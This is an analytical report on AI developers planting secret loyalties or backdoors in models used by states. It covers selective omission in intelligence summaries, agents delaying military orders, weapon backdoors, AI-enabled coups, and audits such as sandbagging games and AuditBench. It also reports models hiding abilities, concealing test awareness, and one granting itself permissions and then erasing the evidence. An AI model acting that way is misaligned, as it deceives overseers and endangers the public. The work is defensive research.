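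A more recent example is the pagers that Israel supplied to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Thousands of them exploded almost simultaneously in September 2024. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners when they arrived and found nothing, Reuters reported, but it had not checked for the kind of sabotage Israel used.

The Crypto AG and pager operations were both run by states against foreigners. The agencies behind them had large budgets and the protection of their own governments, which a developer acting against its own state would lack. The two cases show that a buyer can overlook a rigged product, even for decades, but they are poor evidence that a private company would take such a risk at home.

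Volkswagen, which Banerjee and Aarne mention among their examples of unaccountable corporate power, comes closer. The German carmaker installed software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted, though the same cars emitted far more on the road. Volkswagen deceived regulators in Germany as well as abroad, and its staff kept the secret for years, until outside researchers measured exhaust during ordinary driving. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims. The case shows that a company will sometimes hide its product's behaviour from its own government to sell more, but interfering with soldiers or police would carry a much greater risk than a fraud about pollution.

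An unfounded suspicion of a backdoor can last for decades. In 2000 the US government adopted a standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the world's internet traffic. The standard used "seed" numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor. On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had needed less than half an hour to find their source, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. This makes a backdoor much less plausible, but the doubt had lasted for a quarter of a century because the NSA had not published how it made the numbers. A developer accused of planting a hidden loyalty in a model would have to explain billions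 of weights, and could hardly do so without training records that outsiders can check.

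## Misleading analysts and commanders

A slanted model in an intelligence office does harm by misleading the people who read its output. To shield a company from investigation, it would have to make an analyst miss something, and the analyst's superiors would have to accept the result and act on it. Each of them could notice the problem, but they rarely see the material the model left out of its answer.

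### From a slanted answer to a wrong decision

Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry wants to know who is helping a hostile army buy restricted computer chips. The ministry holds 1,000 recent reports, too many to read in time, so the analyst asks a model which companies seem to be involved. The model's search leaves out several relevant reports that name a shipping firm in which the developer has a stake. It puts the only retrieved report that mentions the firm on the fourth page of results. The model's summary reduces three payments to the firm to "some payments to intermediaries" and describes the evidence against two other companies as strong.

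The analyst checks the reports cited in the summary and finds that they exist, implicate the two companies and are described fairly. The head of section sees an assessment with proper sources, and the minister imposes sanctions on the two companies while the shipping firm keeps trading. A keyword search of the files would have found the firm in seconds, but the analyst had no reason to search for its name.

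Police work may offer fewer chances to catch the error. Detectives investigating bribes for city building contracts might use a search tool on 40,000 seized emails, and the tool might miss one contractor. If they charge someone else, that person's lawyers have a strong motive to look for another suspect, although they depend largely on material the police hand over. If the contractor was the only good suspect, the detectives may close the case without charging anyone, and no defence lawyer would review the emails.

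The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes the extreme case, a model that is "blind" to intelligence incriminating the actor it favours. It also describes a more ordinary effect. When staff ask a model for options, one has to come first, and the model's initial choices can steer even people who revise the text heavily. For example, a commander who receives three plans for relieving a surrounded unit may rewrite half of the first one without considering whether other plans were possible.

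Banerjee and Aarne imagine a broader bias, in which analysts rely on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary's capabilities. That could be disastrous in a war. But like a broad political bias, it is easier to catch than a narrow one, because many people outside the office also count the adversary's ships and missiles.

### Why overall statistics miss a selective omission

The ministry could test the model by measuring how much it leaves out, but an average can hide a slant that affects only a few reports. Suppose the model has to condense all 1,000 reports into a digest, and 10 of them concern the shipping firm, whichever way the planted behaviour got there. It omits 10% of the ordinary reports through honest error and 60% of those ten. The number of omissions is

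0.10 × 990 + 0.60 × 10 = 99 + 6 = 105

which makes an overall omission rate of 10.5%. A model with the same error rate and no slant would omit about 100 reports, and chance alone would commonly move that total by nine or ten from one batch to the next. Even someone who checked every report, but looked only at the total, would see nothing unusual.

A random check of 100 reports will include one about the firm on average, and about a third of such checks will include none. If the digest omitted that one report, the checker will find it among ten or so other omissions and have no reason to single it out. Four of the ten reports about the firm do reach the digest, so an analyst who looks up the firm will find something and may not suspect that there is more.

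Someone who knew to examine those ten reports would find six missing instead of the expected one. A model without a slant would miss six or more in only about one in 7,000 such batches. Targeted audits matter because it is hard to know which ten reports to examine.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many accidental mistakes the model makes. If it omitted only 1% of ordinary reports, the same six deliberate omissions would raise the total from about 10 to about 16, which a careful checker might question. A slant is therefore easier to detect statistically in a more accurate model, although users may also check that model less.

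### How far people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

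Some specialists expect language models to make over-reliance worse. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warned in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass a false sense of understanding on to colleagues. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), said that AI text "washes away signals about who the author is". An analyst reading a raw report might notice that an informant was boasting, but an AI summary can remove the signs of it.

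Experiments have had more mixed results. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After most first answers, participants received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

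Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the technology. People who had identified every practice picture correctly switched on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. These rates include switches to the right answer, so they measure how often the advice changed people's answers, not how often it misled them.

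In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured separately how often people follow wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. In trials where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, so this was the more common mistake.

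West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets are also younger and less experienced than the officers who approve targets.

An Israeli study came closer to real conditions by testing 2,015 military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explaining the system's advice reduced the aversion and made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

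Civilian research also suggests that professionals are less gullible than the early studies implied. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

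This evidence counts against the idea that officers will do whatever the screen recommends, but it is much less reassuring about information the system leaves out. In the aircraft tests, participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people overlook when a system raises no alarm. An officer who distrusts the system can reject a target it proposes, but may have no way of knowing that it left out a report. An explanation of the model's answer may not help either, since it normally covers only the evidence the model used.

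The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from aviation and monitoring that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag. It also describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Searching 1,000 reports for something that may not be there takes far more effort than correcting a label.

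### Good track records and missing feedback

Users might learn from experience which models to trust, but only if they find out when a model was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the adviser was a language model that had always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

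Intelligence analysts often resemble the group without feedback. They may not learn for years, if ever, whether an assessment was right, and a bad outcome may have several causes. Detectives get clearer feedback when a court convicts or acquits somebody, but they get no verdict on a suspect who never appeared in the search results.

One part of the experiment closely resembles the case of a selectively slanted model. After a model had been right four times in a row, it argued for a false answer to a question the participant was unsure about, and it succeeded 96% of the time. The group had only 24 people, all students, with a few minutes and no other sources. Still, the result suggests that a model that is reliable on nearly every subject could mislead people on the one where it is not.

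People were also bad at telling a mistake from a deception. On a seven-point scale, those who had received feedback on the consistently wrong model rated accidental error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. An analyst who discovered a missing report would have even less evidence, and might reasonably log the omission as a bug.

None of these studies observed a working intelligence office or command. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study what shapes their trust in AI, not whether they catch its errors. Nobody appears to have published data on how often serving analysts or commanders fail to notice when a language model leaves something out.

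### Changing a voter's mind and withholding facts from an analyst

The best evidence that covert influence may be weak comes from a study of political persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

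Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in real politics. A developer hoping to change officials' opinions through asides in a drafting tool should therefore expect little success.

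To change a voter's mind about taxes, a chatbot has to overcome the view the voter already holds and what the voter hears from friends, newspapers and politicians. A model that leaves a company out of an analyst's search results has no opinion to overcome, because the analyst doesn't have one about a company that never came up. The analyst also uses the tool on the very subject the developer cares about, whereas a voter can go eight weeks without mentioning taxes. And one missing report could decide whether the police open an investigation, while a one-point shift among voters matters only in a close election.

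Analysts who use a model to search hand over part of the choice of which facts they see. Research on persuasion suggests that this choice matters a great deal, because AI seems to persuade mainly through facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters mainly by supplying more information faster. After practice, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the effect was much smaller when the AI had to argue without evidence. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Researchers who conducted two studies of political chatbots said in a release published by AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

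This makes omission a more plausible danger than covert persuasion, but it does not show that omission would mislead professionals who expect their sources to be incomplete.

### Independent sources and rival agencies

Intelligence services have always had to cope with sources that lie or leave things out, and they usually do this by comparing sources. This should also work against a slanted model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could increase belief as well as reduce it, but later corrections reversed the increase, so misled people can recover if the missing facts reach them.

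In the example of the shipping firm, suppose a rival agency holds the same ten reports and reads them with a different tool that omits 10% of them for unrelated reasons. If the two agencies pool their results, the chance that they miss a given report falls from 60% to 6%. If the rival uses the same model, the chance may stay close to 60%. The Foundation for American Innovation is concerned that offices across the government use the same few models, so a small nudge could reach many of them at once.

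Agencies also have to share what they find, and decision-makers have to listen. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but its dissent did not change the decision to invade. More material doesn't guarantee better judgement either. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) found that financial analysts who adopted an AI platform drew on 40% more sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59%, and heavy workloads made the problem worse. Financial forecasting differs from intelligence work, but both involve reconciling conflicting material against a deadline.

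The protection is probably strongest for large questions that several agencies study for months, such as whether a rival is preparing for war. A developer would have to mislead all of them, along with allied services and journalists. The Foundation for American Innovation also notes that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. The protection is weaker in a targeting cell that has minutes to decide, or in a local police force where only the detectives read the files and suspects are unlikely to point out evidence that the search tool missed.

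## Redirecting software, weapons and operations

An analyst who reads a slanted summary still has to decide what to do. A model acting as an agent sends the message, books the trucks or starts the program itself, so people have to notice the action and reverse it before it takes effect.

Actions are easier to trace than omissions. An agent that sends an order creates a record of what it sent and when, while a summary that leaves out a report looks like any other summary. Redirecting an agent is therefore faster than deceiving its users, but easier to detect. The harm a developer can do this way also depends on how much the state lets the agent do without approval, so a model trained to misroute fuel can do little harm in an office that only lets it write drafts.

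### Agents that pass on orders

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed on January 9, was the department's third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). It sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy called for users to give a first demonstration of each project within six months, but a demonstration is far short of trusting an agent with live orders.

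Suppose a brigade commander wants three battalions at a river crossing by dawn. An AI agent turns the decision into written orders, sends them out, books trucks and fuel, and reserves the road. The commander can read the orders before they go out, each battalion can repeat its orders back by radio, and the supply office can compare the fuel booking with the plan. A digital signature proves only that nobody has altered an order since the commander signed it, so the agent may still have written something other than what the commander meant.

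Delays are harder to recognize as sabotage than false orders are. A battalion sent to the wrong town would probably call to ask why. Armies are used to fuel arriving four hours late, so nobody would suspect the model unless it kept happening to the same units.

In a static deployment, the developer would have to plant the delay before delivery and tie it to a trigger that would later appear in the army's own messages. A developer that runs the service could instead change the model's standing instructions on the day. Either method would work only if the army already let the agent make bookings without approval.

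### Weapons that select or avoid targets

The Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy in weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A language model that translates the operator's orders could affect any of the three.

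The department is paying for that kind of translation. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed instructions into action by a fleet of drones. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group co-sponsored it, wanted commanders to use plain language instead of clicking through menus, and called the human "the ethical decision maker". In a typical design, an order would pass through these steps:

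| Step | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The commander speaks an order | The system mishears it | The operator reads the transcript |
| A language model turns the order into tasks | It drops a limit, such as an area where nobody may fire | The operator approves the tasks on a screen |
| Planning software divides the tasks among the drones | It leaves one sector uncovered | The operator looks at a map, and separate software enforces fixed boundaries |
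| Software on each drone steers it and recognises objects | It picks the wrong object or ignores the right one | Engineers test it before purchase, and the operator watches the video |
| The drone attacks | The attack is a mistake | A person approves the shot or calls it off, if the design and the radio link allow it |

OpenAI limited itself to voice control, while SpaceX and xAI worked on the whole project, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Google's proposal was successful, but the company withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic also submitted a proposal during its dispute with the department over autonomous weapons.

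A voice-control model that drops the word "not" could reverse an order. This is the easiest step to check, because the operator knows the order and can compare it with the tasks on the screen. A company that builds the whole chain can also influence steps where the operator has much less to check the results against.

A weapon could also be trained to spare certain targets. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous weapon with a backdoor that makes it avoid anything displaying a particular visual marking. A frontier developer would need a good deal of preparation to do this. Another company usually makes the recognition software on a small drone, so the developer would need influence over that software too, and someone would have to mark whatever the developer wanted to protect. Commanders would probably ground a fleet that fired on its own side, but this backdoor would be hard to notice because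 a drone that flew past a marked truck would look like another ordinary miss.

### Rules on human judgement and testing

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive. It requires rigorous testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

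The Department of Defense's directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not apply to the agent that books the brigade's fuel, even if an attack depends on that fuel. Other rules on military software may apply to the agent, but they were not written to govern the use of force.

For hidden behaviour, the testing requirement matters more than the phrase about judgement, because operators can judge only what they can see. The January strategy calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release and lists testing among the possible "blockers" to remove. It also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules. Hegseth's memo says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh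 the risks of imperfect alignment".

Congress could write some of those rules into law, so that the board could not change them. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would make the human judgement standard law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It does not define human judgement, so a commander who approves a list in ten seconds might meet the standard.

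### Dispatch, watchlists and police drones

Police mostly use software to decide where officers go and whom they stop. When someone calls for help, a call-taker enters the details, software suggests a priority and a nearby car, and a dispatcher sends the officers. A developer could redirect the model to mark every call from one address as routine. But the dispatcher can overrule the model, and a frightened caller will ring again within minutes. The developer would also have to know the address in advance, or have a model that could work out which calls mattered to the developer.

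A watchlist is a list of people or vehicles that police want to find. When a camera makes a match, the system sends an alert and an officer stops someone, possibly at gunpoint. Adding a name could cause an unjustified stop within minutes, but the person stopped will complain. Removing a name is harder to notice, because no alert appears and no officer knows that one should have.

Officers are supposed to confirm a facial recognition match before acting on it, but this check sometimes fails. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched an old driving licence photograph to footage from a shop. Several people failed to catch the error before the arrest. The software was a specialised program, not a frontier model, and nobody had tampered with it.

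Most police drones carry cameras but no weapons, and some forces send them to emergencies ahead of officers. A pilot watching the live video would quickly notice a drone turning the wrong way. If the drone flew itself and a model only reported what it had seen, the risk would again be that the model deceives officers. It is unclear how often frontier models do any of this work. Local forces also buy so many different systems that one developer would struggle to affect them all.

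### Code that stays after the model has gone

Model-written code goes through the most steps before it has a physical effect. One of the programmer's colleagues reviews it, automated tests and security scanners check it for faults, and an official approves it before it goes into use. A flaw that passes all these checks may surface only months later, when messages on a radio network or a dispatch computer stop getting through.

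These checks are more likely to work than inspecting a model's weights, because code is text that a person or a different model can read. But a model can write code much faster than people can carefully review it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that the department's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. Reviewers may not get much time, because one of the January strategy's projects, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

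Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence compromises a popular American coding agent. The agent puts exploitable flaws into American software, but rarely enough that they look like normal errors. When the company discovers the problem nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe, and the government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

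If the developer were the attacker, it would not need to break in, but the later steps would be harder. A large intelligence service has the staff to exploit flaws in many networks at once. A company would need a way into the military's closed networks, or flaws that took effect without anyone exploiting them. It would also be sabotaging a product that its other customers use, unless the model behaved this way only in military work. The tests of Chinese coding models suggest that a model could be this selective, since the quality of their code varied with the customer described, though nobody has shown that the developers intended this.

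An army that switches to a new scheduling agent gets rid of the old one's behaviour the same day, but any harmful code an old model wrote stays in service until somebody finds and rewrites it. A record of which model wrote which lines would at least narrow the search.

### Why a few battalions may be enough

*AI-Enabled Coups* bases its military case on past coups. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter may therefore gain more from delaying many units at the right moment than from commanding them. If 15 battalions could reach a capital within a night, for example, a plotter would need eight to command a majority, but might win with three if the other twelve received no clear orders until morning.

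In Spain's failed coup of February 1981, the other units did get clear orders. About 200 Civil Guards seized the parliament in Madrid while a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then condemned the coup on television, and it collapsed within a day. The outcome might have been different if those calls had not gone through, or if the commanders had heard that the king supported the plot.

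Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which military AI could replace the soldiers a plotter would otherwise need:

- A head of state or senior officer gets the military to adopt systems that obey that one person.
- A developer supplies systems that pass every test but have a secret loyalty.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else disables some autonomous systems and seizes others.
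- Someone uses AI to build a private force quickly and in secret.

A developer could exploit the state's reliance most directly by building secret loyalties into its AI systems. In one scenario, the head of a national AI project passes a hidden loyalty from each generation of AI to the next, until the AI in drones, tanks and communication networks all has it. Combat robots then surround the White House, and the generals cannot override them. Checks at purchase would come too late, because the systems that built the military's AI were already loyal to someone else.

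In another scenario, which needs no robots and is much closer to existing technology, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, as Singh argues, this could keep most of them in barracks. The plotters here are officers, but a developer that ran the service could send the same message without hacking it.

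A developer without armed followers could not hold a capital. Freezing every military unit in the country would be an enormous act of sabotage, but it would not remove the government. To take power, the developer would need either the advanced robots described in the scenarios or armed human allies, any of whom might reveal the plan. With current technology, a developer's ability to delay the army would therefore be most dangerous if it helped someone who already has troops, such as a general or a president who refuses to leave office.

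### One model in many units

Copies of a model have the same weights, so a condition that triggers a planted behaviour in one can trigger it in all of them at the same moment, without any communication between them. Human conspirators, by contrast, have to recruit one another, and each new recruit may report the plot.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way by accident. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes hit organisations that had little in common except the software, grounding flights and disrupting emergency call lines in several American states. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many machines needed repair by hand, which took days.

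Buying from many manufacturers may protect a military less than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues point out that if one project's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, it may use the same software across them, and a few flaws could then compromise most of those systems.

American drone policy spreads this risk across manufacturers but concentrates it in software. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported plans to buy about 60,000 drones from several companies, so a fault in one company's aircraft would not necessarily ground the others. The drone contest, however, seeks one layer of software to run them all, and a fault in that layer could stop every type of drone at once. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) said in November that the department would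 publish the results when the contest ends. The 30-day rule for new models also concentrates the risk, because it would bring a faulty version to every level of the military at roughly the same time.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a November 30 memo that sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A single headquarters could still require several different models, but a common system would be cheaper and easier to train people on.

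Davidson and colleagues recommend that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on a neural network. The switch would stop drones that joined a coup. But whoever got hold of it could also ground drones that might have resisted one, so access to it would need as much protection as the weapons.

### Soldiers, separate software and the risk of exposure

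States still rely mostly on people to use force. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, and they can act without an AI model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup. People also have telephones, televisions and colleagues, so they would soon hear information that contradicted a false message in one system. These are strong objections to the coup scenarios as a description of 2026. They are less reassuring about the risk of a few hours' delay, because soldiers who are willing to act still need fuel and orders.

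A second objection is that weapons often run their own software. A tank's gun does not depend on a chatbot, and machines from different companies may be unable to exchange data at all. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes Operation Jailbreak, an Army initiative that asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the systems could communicate. This incompatibility, though accidental, also slows down anyone trying to misuse the machines, but the Army is removing it so that the machines can fight together. The January strategy likewise requires new AI systems to have open connections that other companies can use. Open connections make a bad component easier to replace, but they also let each component influence more systems.

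The risk of exposure may be the strongest deterrent. In a hypothetical case, a developer plants a behaviour in the copies of a model used at 20 headquarters, each of which has an independent 10% chance of discovering it before the chosen day. The probability that none of them finds it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. One discovery would expose every copy because they are all the same, so the uniformity that makes simultaneous failure possible also makes the plan fragile. After a failed attempt with a static deployment, the state would still have the model, and investigators could run it again on the same messages.

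A developer could reduce the risk of exposure by interfering less. A single late fuel delivery would look like bad luck, and even a careful inquiry might attribute it to a bug. If twelve battalions lost their orders on the night of a coup, suspicion would immediately fall on the software they share, but the prospect of exposure would then deter only a plotter who expected the coup to fail.

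## Finding hidden behaviour before and during use

A state that worries a developer may have planted hidden behaviour in a model can test the model with prompts, examine its weights, ask for its training data and records, or monitor it in use. Which of these checks the state can carry out depends mostly on what the developer and the contract allow.

| Method | What the tester needs | What counts as a finding | What it tends to miss |
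|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box audit | Permission to send the model prompts | Answers that change with a detail that should make no difference | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tries |
| White-box audit | The weights, and people who can interpret them | Signs of a trigger, or of an aim that the answers do not reveal | Behaviour unlike what the tools look for |
| Inspection of training data | The complete data and its origins | Examples that would teach the behaviour | Disguised examples, and data the developer left out |
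| Tamper-evident training records | Records that the developer began before training | A mismatch between the records, the data and the delivered weights | Harmful training that the developer recorded accurately |
| Monitoring in use | Logs of real work, and someone to read them | An action that the task does not explain | Rare behaviour that looks like ordinary error |

### Questioning the model

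A ministry that rents a model as a service can usually do only a black-box audit. Auditors give the model the same task many times while varying one detail, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek when it varied the description of the customer. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the detail affects the model's behaviour, but this does not show that anyone intended it.

The hard part is guessing which detail of a test case to change. A secret loyalty is somewhat easier to look for than an arbitrary backdoor because somebody has to benefit from it, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats this as a starting point for defenders. A ministry worried about its supplier can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether they name the developer, its executives or its investors. This would not help if the model favoured a politician whom nobody connects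 with the company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a discouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two hid some of their ability during tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the two that hid their ability, using black-box methods and some measurements of internal activity. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

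The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It caught the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the first team had added the odd habits to cause false alarms. But a developer that wanted to fool evaluators could also train its models to do so.

Retraining worked better for removing the problem than for proving it existed. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it, but training on other tasks did not work. A state that holds the weights may therefore be able to undo this kind of sabotage without being sure it was there, if it knows which task to retrain the model on.

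Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained the versions to confess much less often. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the version under investigation to continue, raised this to 58%.

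Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to admit to it. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The allowance of ten guesses was generous. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study does not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

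In one of the 14 behaviours, which resembles a bias towards particular customers, the model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation, and tools that examined the model's internals did not help. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

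Hidden behaviour is harder to find the narrower the conditions that trigger it. Lamerton and Roger reported that black-box audits rarely found the narrow secret loyalty they had trained into a model, but inspecting the training data revealed it.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with a model's weights can record its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while working on a prompt. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps auditors. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams try to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only send queries did not.

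The exercise doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), auditors using earlier tools could not find the cause in this model without the training data. This is a problem for a ministry with a static deployment, which has the weights but probably not the data.

A newer method may make access to the training data less important. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in plain language, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction. Without seeing the training data, auditing agents with this tool could identify the objective that Marks and colleagues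 had planted.

Anthropic has used the method on its own models before release. It revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being tested but its answer did not mention this. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its internal activity characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

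Bazzani and Mossing (2026) noted in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that these descriptions often contain significant false claims, and that applying the method to every word of a long transcript costs too much. Working with a small open-weight model, they reduced the errors by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones late in training. To save money, they averaged the model's activity over longer stretches of text. Averaging made it harder to recover a secret word that showed up mostly at one point, but easier to spot that the model had invented a result, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage.

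Investigators would often ask why the model gave a wrong answer, but neither longer training nor the other changes made the method better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused the error. The model that writes the descriptions can also add its own inferences, so auditors have to check the descriptions by other means, such as altering the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

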